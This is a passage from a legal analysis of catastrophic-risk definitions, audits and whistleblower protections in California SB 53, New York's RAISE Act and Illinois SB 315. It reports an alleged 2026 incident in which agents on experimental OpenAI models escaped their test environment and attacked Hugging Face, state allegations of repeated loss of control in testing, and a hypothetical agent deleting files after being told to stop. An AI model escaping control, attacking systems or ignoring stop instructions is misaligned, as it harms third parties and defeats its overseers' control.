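Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. If the US military lawfully used a frontier model in an attack that killed 100 people, the developer would not have to treat that use as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal conduct or the actions of foreign governments. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

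The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It seems to add nothing, since the definition already requires a material contribution. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet had asked for a broader exclusion that would end a developer's obligations once an unaffiliated company had substantially modified its model. Without such a provision, a developer that publishes its model's parameters arguably has to consider what others could turn the model into.

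The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 has its own copy of the definition, which covers foundation models of any size.

### From the July draft to the enacted text

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the earlier definition in an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The table compares it with the text Newsom signed.

| Element | July 2025 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
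| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting equity value |
| Event | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Single incident |
| Weapons | Expert-level help | Expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | Model conducts the attack or assists in it | Model conducts the attack without meaningful human oversight |
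| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Model evades its developer or user | Model evades its developer or user |
| Exclusions | None | Public information, lawful federal activity, no material contribution |

Only the change to the casualty figure clearly widened the definition. The most damaging change narrowed its coverage of cyberattacks. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step as it writes code to shut down a regional power grid, and 60 hospital patients die. The July draft covered this because the model had assisted, but the enacted text does not because people supervised the model throughout.

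In September the committee still argued that models let people without expertise carry out large cyberattacks, although the amended bill no longer covered attacks in which a model merely helps. Existing criminal penalties for the attackers don't seem to justify this omission, because criminal law also punishes people who build biological weapons, and legislators kept help with those weapons on the bill's list.

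Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" matters most for theft. If a model working alone took $20,000 from each of 60,000 retirement accounts over eight months, the total would be $1.2 billion. The July draft would have treated this as one scheme, but under the enacted text the developer could argue that there were 60,000 incidents.

Replacing "rights in money or property" probably changed less. Money in a bank account is a form of intangible property, and the committee still used the old phrase in its September commentary, so it seems to have seen little difference. Excluding equity losses did narrow the definition, since a model that caused a stock market crash could otherwise have met the $1 billion threshold within minutes.

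The July draft also defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do one of the listed things, and required the harm to arise from an incident involving such a capability. Legislators merged that term into the main definition, which now requires the model to be doing one of those things when the harm occurs.

### Why 50 people and $1 billion?

The committee gave reasons for including the listed conduct in the definition, but none for the figures. It came closest in its July analysis, where it wrote that the high threshold captures "only the most dire situations". That is a reason for a high number, but not for 100 in particular. In September the committee listed the amendments that had narrowed the bill, but did not mention that the casualty figure had been halved. The act's findings do not discuss the figures either.

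New York's RAISE Act is a likely source for the July numbers. The state's legislature had passed that bill in June with thresholds of 100 casualties and $1 billion, and the committee noted that the two bills defined risks in similar ways. Borrowing the numbers would not justify them or explain the later change to 50.

The change from 100 to 50 probably makes little difference to a company's planning. Nobody can predict whether a future attack with a nerve agent would kill 60 people or 110, so a developer that prepares for one has to prepare for the other. The increase in the dollar figure, from $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion, matters more. An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $700 million of property would have met the vetoed bill's threshold but would not meet SB 53's. Without a stated reason for the higher figure, such as the cost of past disasters or the point at which state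 emergency services can no longer cope, it is hard to argue that $1 billion is too high or too low.

### The duties that depend on the definition

A large frontier developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and risks from internal use, such as a model that gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

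The act sets no minimum for any of these subjects. The July draft required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to state how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The enacted text requires a company to describe its approach, so an honest description of a weak approach would probably comply. The legal force comes from the duty to follow the published framework. A company that promises to hold back any model that fails a certain test can owe a penalty for releasing one, but a promise only to consider the results is much harder to break.

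Anthropic defended this design in a letter of support that the committee reproduced, arguing that SB 53 would turn practices that it and several competitors already followed into legal duties. Without the law, competition might push developers to weaken their safety programs. The duty to publicly justify changes to a framework gives some protection, because rivals, journalists and regulators can compare the old and new versions, but it does nothing about a framework that was weak from the start.

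To meet opponents' concerns, legislators also removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and moved assessments of internal risks from public documents to confidential summaries for the state. Removing the audits departed from the advice of the working group, which had emphasized independent evaluation. The use of revenue to identify large developers also departed from that advice, since the group's report had cautioned against thresholds based on company size.

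The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies that can owe it, those with $500 million in revenue. The business groups called it excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. The act ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so a minor error should cost far less than the maximum.

The definition also limits which local rules SB 53 overrides. The act overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city could still regulate bias in the same companies' models unless another state or federal law prevented it.

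### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

The state's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, so evidence about compliance in the act's first year comes mainly from journalists, watchdog groups and court filings. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

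In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI might have violated it. The group said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is right, OpenAI may have broken its own framework, and SB 53 allows a penalty for that even if nobody was harmed.

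The allegation concerned a risk that the act already covers, so it is little evidence of whether companies assess other risks. SB 53 gives them a reason to leave those other risks out of their frameworks. A developer that added a commitment on discrimination would risk a dispute over whether breaking it was a violation, and it could avoid that risk by leaving the subject out. Anthropic's letter described the frameworks as covering risks of mass casualties or substantial monetary damage, which suggests that companies take the statutory definition as the natural boundary for their frameworks, though they may assess bias elsewhere.

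A more serious test came from an attack in July 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

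On these facts, the models engaged in two kinds of conduct the act lists, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. But neither the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions any deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, so the attack was too small to be a catastrophe under the act. It could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, since agents that can break into Hugging Face might also break into a hospital network. SB 53 required OpenAI to have a plan for that risk, but it sets no penalty for the attack.

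OpenAI responded in August by asking California legislators to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had opposed the act before its models attacked Hugging Face.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and lost control of its agents more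 than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported those cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The older laws have no casualty threshold. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance need only affect a community or a considerable number of people. Under these laws, Bonta can also ask the court to make OpenAI change its testing and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53's only remedy against a developer that breaks its framework is a civil penalty.

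The fines he is seeking are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match the maximum fine for a single breach of SB 53. It may be able to use both laws, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, which could in principle include SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. When California sued, at least eight states were already suing the company over ChatGPT's effects on its users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide, the Associated Press reported. Those harms affected people one at a time and fall outside SB 53.

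## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the act had its own definition of a covered harm. New York later replaced that definition with California's. Illinois copied California's definition in 2026 and added an annual audit.

### New York's original definition

The bill's sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, compared it to seatbelts and airbags in a statement in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). A seatbelt protects one person at a time, but the bill's duties concerned only disasters. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a critical harm was the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in "damages to rights in money or property". A large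 developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, in one of two ways:

- Someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A model acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a human did it. Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence counted, and so did soliciting or aiding one.

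The bill set a strict test for harm that another person inflicted. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. The conduct also had to be something that better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated. In nearly every weapons scenario, another person inflicts the harm. A developer could have argued that a terrorist attack was never a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot to millions of people. If that argument had succeeded, the weapons category would have covered very little.

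New York's definition of a frontier model also included models distilled from a larger one, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. SB 1047 had left such models out. But New York's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that spent $6 million to distil a rival's model would have had no duties.

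### What New York changed

Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, a common arrangement in New York known as a chapter amendment. They introduced the new text on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

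The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amended text, repeals the original article and substitutes California's definition of catastrophic risk. The casualty figure fell from 100 to more than 50, but the definition became narrower in most other respects. Two cases show how the changes work against each other:

- An unsupervised model attacks a water system once, and 70 people die. The original text did not cover this, because fewer than 100 people were hurt. The amended text does.
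- An unsupervised model attacks 12 hospitals over a year, and 10 patients die each time. Nothing in the original text prevented adding the 120 deaths together. Under the amended text, the developer could argue that there were 12 incidents, each far below the threshold.

The amendments also shortened the list of crimes. If a model acting alone set fires that destroyed $2 billion of empty buildings, the original text would have covered the fires as arson. The amended text lists only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft, so it would cover the fires only if the model had also escaped its developer's or user's control. The amendments stopped counting lost equity as damage and added exclusions for public information and lawful federal activity.

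Some of the changes widened the definition. The amended text adds a separate category for a model that evades control. It also drops the strict test for harm that another person inflicts, and requires only that the developer's activity materially contribute to the harm. As a result, it probably covers more cases of help with weapons, provided that the help is at an expert level and the information was not already public.

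### The deployment ban and the penalties

Under the original act, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, development and evaluation, so a company could have broken the law without selling access to a dangerous model. But the ban would not have applied to models being tested, like those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

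A first violation could cost up to $10 million, and a repeat violation up to $30 million. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction, which probably could have included an order to take a model off the market.

The amended act cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, drops the express power to seek an injunction, and removes the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A developer may now release such a model as long as it follows its own framework and describes the risk honestly. The only remaining bar on deployment is that a large frontier developer may not operate in New York without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

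The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. On paper, the ban on unsafe deployment therefore seems to have been in effect for about a week before she signed its replacement.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists an annual audit and employee protections among the provisions that New York dropped, but the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 contains neither. Cooley probably worked from an earlier version, since its account of which companies the act originally covered also differs from the passed bill.

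New York's RAISE Act kept slightly stronger provisions than California's SB 53. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, whereas SB 53 requires them only to describe their approach. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. The office probably could not require companies to report on discrimination, because any new requirement has to fit the act's purpose, which the legislature's findings describe in terms of catastrophic risk.

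### How Illinois came to the same definition

Illinois lawmakers announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026 in a package of eight bills, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 eight days later, according to the newspaper group CNHI. CNHI reported that lawmakers, at the urging of industry lobbyists, were trying to set a de facto national standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

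The industry benefits from a shared definition because companies can reuse the framework they wrote for California in any state that adopts it. A state that added discrimination or harm to children would require new work. This gives the first state to legislate a lot of influence. Once California had settled on more than 50 casualties, a single incident and a short list of conduct, Illinois legislators could adopt those choices for uniformity without deciding whether they were right.

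Some of the language copied from California also fits Illinois law poorly. The definition covers conduct that would be "the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human committed it. In Illinois criminal law, assault means making someone fear imminent violence, while causing bodily harm is battery, a separate crime that the list omits. A court would probably read "assault" broadly enough to include battery, but legislators could have avoided the problem by drafting the list for Illinois.

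Summaries of the shared definition are not always reliable either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists fraud among the crimes, but the only kind of fraud the definition covers is theft by false pretense, so a deception that took nobody's property would not count. Wiley's alert on the New York act gives the loss-of-control category a condition that belongs to the definition of a critical safety incident.

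The three laws differ more in how states administer and enforce them:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
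| State body in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| City and county rules | Overrides recent local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers | No provision | Reserves regulation of frontier models to the state |

The last row matters most for harms short of catastrophe. California's override covers only rules on catastrophic risk, but Illinois made all regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". If Chicago passed an ordinance requiring developers to test frontier models for discrimination, a developer could argue that SB 315 forbids it, even though SB 315 does nothing about discrimination. An ordinance on hiring tools would have a better chance, since it would regulate employers, whatever kind of model they used. The clause mentions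 only frontier models, so Davis Wright Tremaine goes too far in describing it as a bar on local regulation of AI.

### What an Illinois auditor can examine

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audits as checks of the developer's compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes them less accurately, as safety audits of frontier models.

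In the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315, the audit covers the section on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. It does not cover the separate sections on incident reporting and whistleblowers, although a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. The auditor has access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

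The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audits start in 2028, which gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

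If a developer's framework commits it to withholding any model that gives novices substantial help in a test on biological weapons, the auditor can compare the test results with the release decision and report a broken commitment. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty. For this kind of risk, the audit fixes a weakness in California's approach, under which the state would have to rely on leaks or the company's own account.

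Now suppose the same model ranks older job applicants below younger ones with the same record. The framework contains no commitment about this, so the auditor has no standard to check the model's behaviour against. If the auditor came across internal messages about the bias, the report's required contents would include no obvious place for them. The developer may also impose confidentiality terms to protect trade secrets and business information, so the auditor might not be free to raise the problem elsewhere.

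Even on catastrophic risk, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own plan and need not judge whether the plan is good. Anthropic proposed a more demanding version in June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Independent evaluators would examine the models themselves, publish a review, and state whether they disagreed with the company's view of the overall risk. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. These changes would make audits much stronger but would not extend them to discrimination.

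Auditors can find harms of that kind. The committee's analysis cites a 2016 ProPublica investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reported that the program rated Black defendants 77 percent more likely to reoffend than white defendants, after controlling for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending. The committee also cites Twitter's image-cropping tool. Users noticed that it favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter later confirmed the pattern. ProPublica worked from outside the company, whereas an Illinois auditor will have far better access to a developer's records but no instruction to look for bias.

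### California's SB 813 has no harm threshold

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that sets up a system for designating expert AI auditors. McNerney cited "real threats to humanity" in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the law is not limited to such threats.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop procedures by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with expertise in assessing "the risks posed by an AI system or model". The law does not list the risks or set a minimum number of casualties, a computing threshold or a revenue test. A designated organization could therefore check a small company's résumé-ranking tool for age bias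 or test whether a frontier model helps users with weapons.

But the law does not require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating an AI system. Failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, to create a state registry of AI auditors.

A company's main legal reason to use SB 813 would be help in defending lawsuits. An audit done to a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence when someone claims that an AI system caused harm, whether the claim comes from one rejected job applicant or the families of 200 people killed in an attack. This gives companies some reason to check for ordinary harms, but probably not a strong one, because a careful audit might also find problems that a claimant could use.

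A July 2026 draft of the bill went further. It would have created a state commission, including a representative of workers and one of civil society, to write standards that took account of a system's intended purpose and the populations it affected. These criteria are close to the questions about context that Newsom had accused SB 1047 of ignoring. Legislators removed the commission and the criteria before he signed the bill.

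### SB 3444 and the threshold as a shield

Illinois also considered a bill that used the same kind of threshold to protect developers. SB 3444 would have given them immunity from liability for the worst disasters, and OpenAI supported it, according to a Wired report reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) on the Illinois news site Capitol Fax.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines critical harm much as New York's original act did: the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a mass-casualty weapon or a model's autonomous criminal conduct. A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before releasing the model.

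New York's bill used a threshold of 100 casualties to define when a harm was serious enough to create duties, while SB 3444 used it to define when victims could lose their right to compensation. Suppose a developer has published its documents but has been negligent, and a court would award $5 million for each death. If its model, acting alone, commits a crime that kills 99 people, the developer could owe $495 million, but if the crime kills 100, the developer would owe nothing.

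Other parts of the definition also have opposite effects in New York's act and SB 3444. New York's original act had no single-incident clause, so deaths from separate attacks could count together. This widened developers' duties, whereas the same omission in SB 3444 would have widened their immunity. SB 3444 also counted more crimes than New York's act, including those of ordinary negligence, and so would have protected developers in more cases. A job applicant rejected by a biased model could still have sued, because discrimination was not a critical harm. The immunity would have applied only to the disasters that lawmakers elsewhere treat as the most important to prevent.

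Immunity can be a reasonable trade if companies do something valuable in return, such as publishing safety information they would otherwise keep secret. SB 3444 required little. A developer could have qualified by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements, letting a federal agency evaluate its models, or complying with another state's substantially similar framework. A company already complying with California's SB 53 could probably have claimed immunity in Illinois without doing anything more.

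Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*), one day after passing SB 315. SB 315 has no such shield and leaves existing remedies in place.

Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which had the same title as Representative Didech's proposal on public safety and child protection. Fortune reported that the bill set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 deaths or serious injuries, but would also have made developers liable if a model caused a single child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* is a referral in February 2026. Didech later spoke at the signing of SB 315, which kept the catastrophe threshold and left out the child protection plan.

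## Whistleblower protection and incident reporting limited to catastrophe

California and New York require no audits, and an Illinois auditor will check a developer's compliance only once a year. Otherwise, the states learn about unpublished problems mostly from employees who speak up and from the incident reports that developers must file. The definition of catastrophic risk limits both sources.

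### What an employee may disclose under SB 53

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" for two kinds of disclosure, or to block those disclosures through a contract or company policy. The employee may disclose that the developer has violated the act. The employee may also warn that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the developer has broken no law.

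In the text that AGORA reproduces, the employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. This section does not protect a covered employee who tells a journalist, even if the danger is urgent.

The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation or a danger of this kind, not proof. An engineer who warns that a model gives testers a workable procedure for a nerve agent is still protected if the procedure later turns out to be flawed, provided her belief was reasonable when she reported it.

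The right to report violations covers more than it appears to, because SB 53 made several kinds of corporate failure illegal. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Governor Newsom's expert group had pointed out that a company can release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it departs from its published framework, so an employee can report the departure without estimating how many people might die.

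An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her disclosure probably contributed to the company's decision, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports each quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

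*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group Institute for Law and AI, identifies a weakness in the internal channel. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company works out who she is and fires her. The act does not expressly forbid companies to try to identify her.

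### Who counts as a covered employee

Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", the events that developers must report to the state. LawAI thinks the phrase could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few safety team members who work on catastrophic risk, and courts may have to decide which.

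The act's incident definition determines whose job is covered, and a covered employee can warn about a danger before anything has happened. Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, misreads the act in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025). She criticizes the definition as a "high bar" because she thinks a concern has to result in a death or a similar event before an employee can report it.

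Her complaint about the people the act leaves out is stronger. Legislators removed contractors from the bill in September 2025, so the act does not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. LawAI notes that frontier companies often hire contractors to do this work. A contractor may therefore see dangerous behavior before any covered employee does and still have less protection.

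Coverage also depends on the computing threshold. Using public information, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only one large frontier developer, OpenAI. An employee of another company who was worried about a catastrophe could not be sure that the act applied to her employer.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which covers general-purpose models of any size and includes model theft that causes only property damage. Illinois's SB 315 defines a covered employee the same way but uses a single incident definition throughout, which covers only frontier models and excludes such thefts. An engineer who protects a developer's smaller models against theft could therefore be a covered employee in California but not in Illinois.

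### What California's general whistleblower law adds

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, or to someone at the company with authority over them or the problem. SB 53 expressly preserves these rights. Any employee of a frontier developer, including a salesperson or an accountant, can therefore report a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or an incident the company should have reported.

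Section 1102.5 does not protect warnings about lawful dangers, and LawAI points out that it doesn't extend to contractors either. California therefore protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, but it protects warnings about lawful dangers only when they come from covered employees and the danger is catastrophic. A warning about a lawful danger that might kill ten people has no protection under either statute.

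The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that SB 53 needed no whistleblower section because existing law already covered AI safety. In a letter the committee reproduced, they said existing law deliberately ties protection to illegal conduct, which makes clear to everyone what qualifies. They also cited a state law on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

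Neither of those laws fills the gap. The working-conditions law protects people who report hazards in their own workplace, which don't include a model's harm to its users. Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects employees who report fraud against shareholders. It could help someone who reported that their publicly traded company had lied to investors about a model's safety, but not someone who reported a danger the company had never denied.

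The groups' argument about clarity was stronger. They argued that researchers can disagree in good faith about what is risky, and that "specific and substantial danger" invites such disagreement. A rule based on illegality is easier to apply, but it works only if the law already forbids the conduct, which is often not the case with new technology.

### Bad medical advice and unequal treatment of applicants

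Suppose a data analyst at a large frontier developer in San Francisco, whose job has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, finds that the company's model often tells people with heart attack symptoms to wait until morning. She also finds that it ranks older job applicants below younger ones with the same record. Her manager tells her to drop both subjects, but she wants to tell the state.

SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports harm from a model's bad medical advice or its ranking of applicants. The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident involving listed conduct. Bad medical advice is not listed, and the patients fall ill at different times and places. Ranking applicants fails the definition for similar reasons. Moving the employee to the safety team would not help, because the harms she wants to report fall outside the definition.

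The analyst's report about the job applicants is probably protected under section 1102.5, because state and federal law prohibit age discrimination in hiring. The company might argue that it has broken no law, since the employers who use the model make the hiring decisions. But protection depends on whether the information discloses a violation of the law, and the committee's summary of the statute does not require the violation to be the company's own. The analyst would also need reasonable cause to think the ranking was unlawful and not merely unfair, and the comparison of applicants with identical records would help to show that she had it.

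The medical report is harder to protect, although it concerns a danger to life. If the company advertises the model as reliable on medical questions and knows it is not, she could report a suspected breach of consumer protection law. If the company makes no such claim and tells users to see a doctor, she may not be able to point to any law it has broken. Luskin notes that California courts also allow lawsuits over firings that violate public policy. That policy must come from a statute, regulation or constitutional provision, so the analyst would face much the same difficulty.

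The same analyst in New York would have clearer protection. The state's general whistleblower law protects an employee who reasonably believes that an employer's practice "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", according to the New York State Senate's published text. It sets no minimum number of casualties, so advice that could kill one heart patient at a time would probably qualify. The law applies whether or not the disclosure is part of her job duties, and it covers former employees and independent contractors, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. She would normally have to try in good faith to notify her employer before going to a public body.

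New York's law is less helpful to her on discrimination. An unfair ranking does not endanger health or safety, so the law would protect her only if she believed that her employer's own practice was illegal. A developer could reply that its customers were the ones discriminating.

None of this protection comes from the RAISE Act, which has no section on whistleblowers in its final form. The California committee wrote in September 2025 that the act protected employees and contractors, but it was citing an early print of the bill. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the bill that rewrote the act, preserves rights and remedies under other laws. A New York employee who reports a breach of the RAISE Act after it takes effect in January 2027 can rely on the general law, because the breach is a violation of law.

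In Illinois, SB 315 excludes both of the analyst's reports for the same reasons as SB 53, but the state's general Whistleblower Act, as amended from 2025, covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. California gives the analyst less protection for the report on medical advice than the other two states do, even though it passed the first frontier AI law and wrote a special chapter for whistleblowers. This is because its general statute covers only violations of law. Legislators could have extended that statute to public health dangers in every industry, but they protected only reports of catastrophic dangers from AI, and only for some employees.

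### Can an employee tell whether a risk is catastrophic?

LawAI argues that the threshold will discourage people from speaking up, because the harm from a new AI risk is hard to calculate and the wording suggests that a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report. Luskin calls the standard "difficult to prove, arbitrary and ambiguous" and compares it with the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law that protects whistleblowers however much money is at stake.

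She also claims that SB 53 departs from standard whistleblower law by requiring more than a good-faith belief. LawAI disagrees, and describes reasonable cause as friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. LawAI is right about the belief standard, but the problem is what an employee must believe. Reasonably believing that a model is dangerous is not enough if the employee has no idea whether it could harm 51 people at once.

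How much this matters depends on the type of risk. Someone who learns that a model can guide a novice through making a contagious pathogen can reasonably believe that more than 50 people could die. An engineer who sees an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, delete a customer's files after being told to stop has a harder decision. To connect that event to 50 casualties, she would need to know which other systems the agent could reach and what would happen if it damaged them, and her employer may be the only one who knows.

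SB 53's rules on the burden of proof help an employee show why the company fired her, but first she has to show that her disclosure was of a protected kind. Nobody can give her a binding answer on that in advance, so she must decide whether to risk her job on a judgment that a court might make years later. Luskin expects companies to use the definition's qualifications to argue for the narrowest reading.

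The single-incident clause makes the judgment even harder. LawAI gives the example of a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times, a risk an employee might not be able to report as catastrophic. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin criticizes this exclusion, noting that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful but injured and killed people.

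The whistleblower chapter also covers less than the incident rules. A developer must tell the state if it loses control of a model and one person dies, but an employee who warns beforehand that the model might escape and kill one person has no protection unless the company is also violating the act or some other law. LawAI observes that protecting such warnings could have helped companies avoid these incidents.

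A protected report may also lead to no action. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliating, which is 0.002 percent of the minimum revenue of a large frontier developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater deterrent because a court can award damages.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025, would have avoided the threshold problem. According to Luskin, it covers current and former employees and independent contractors who in good faith report a possible AI security vulnerability or violation, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The San Francisco analyst would still need to show that bad medical advice could count as a vulnerability or violation, but she would not have to predict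 the number of victims.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

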